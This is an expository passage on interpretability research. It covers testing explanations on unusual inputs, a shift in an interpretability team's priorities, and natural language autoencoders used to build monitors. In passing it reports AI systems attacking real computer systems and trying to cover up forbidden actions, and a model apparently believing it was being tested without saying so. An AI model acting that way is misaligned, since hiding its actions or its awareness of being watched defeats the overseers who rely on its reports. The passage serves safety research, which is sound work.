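Success at prediction is the right standard for the developer's purpose, because she wants to predict what the model will do. But researchers can score only predictions about situations they can create, and she is worried about the others. They can narrow the gap by testing explanations on inputs unlike those used to find them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) calls for such tests in response to Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable, and suggests trying nonsense text,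 malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. The post also proposes the useful baseline that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Huang and colleagues' work on altered prompts is a partial example of such testing, and causal features often did predict better there.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how they work together, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading it. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover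 up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

Monitoring a system and investigating an incident require different kinds of interpretability. A monitor has to raise an alarm at the right times, so it can use any signal that reliably accompanies bad behaviour, even if the signal has no effect on that behaviour. An investigator who wants to prevent the next incident needs to know what causes the behaviour.

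Monitoring has moved far from tracing mechanisms, as one of the newer tools shows. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the describing model could add its own inferences. Lindsey says that tools for turning activations into text already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be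 a primary line of defence.
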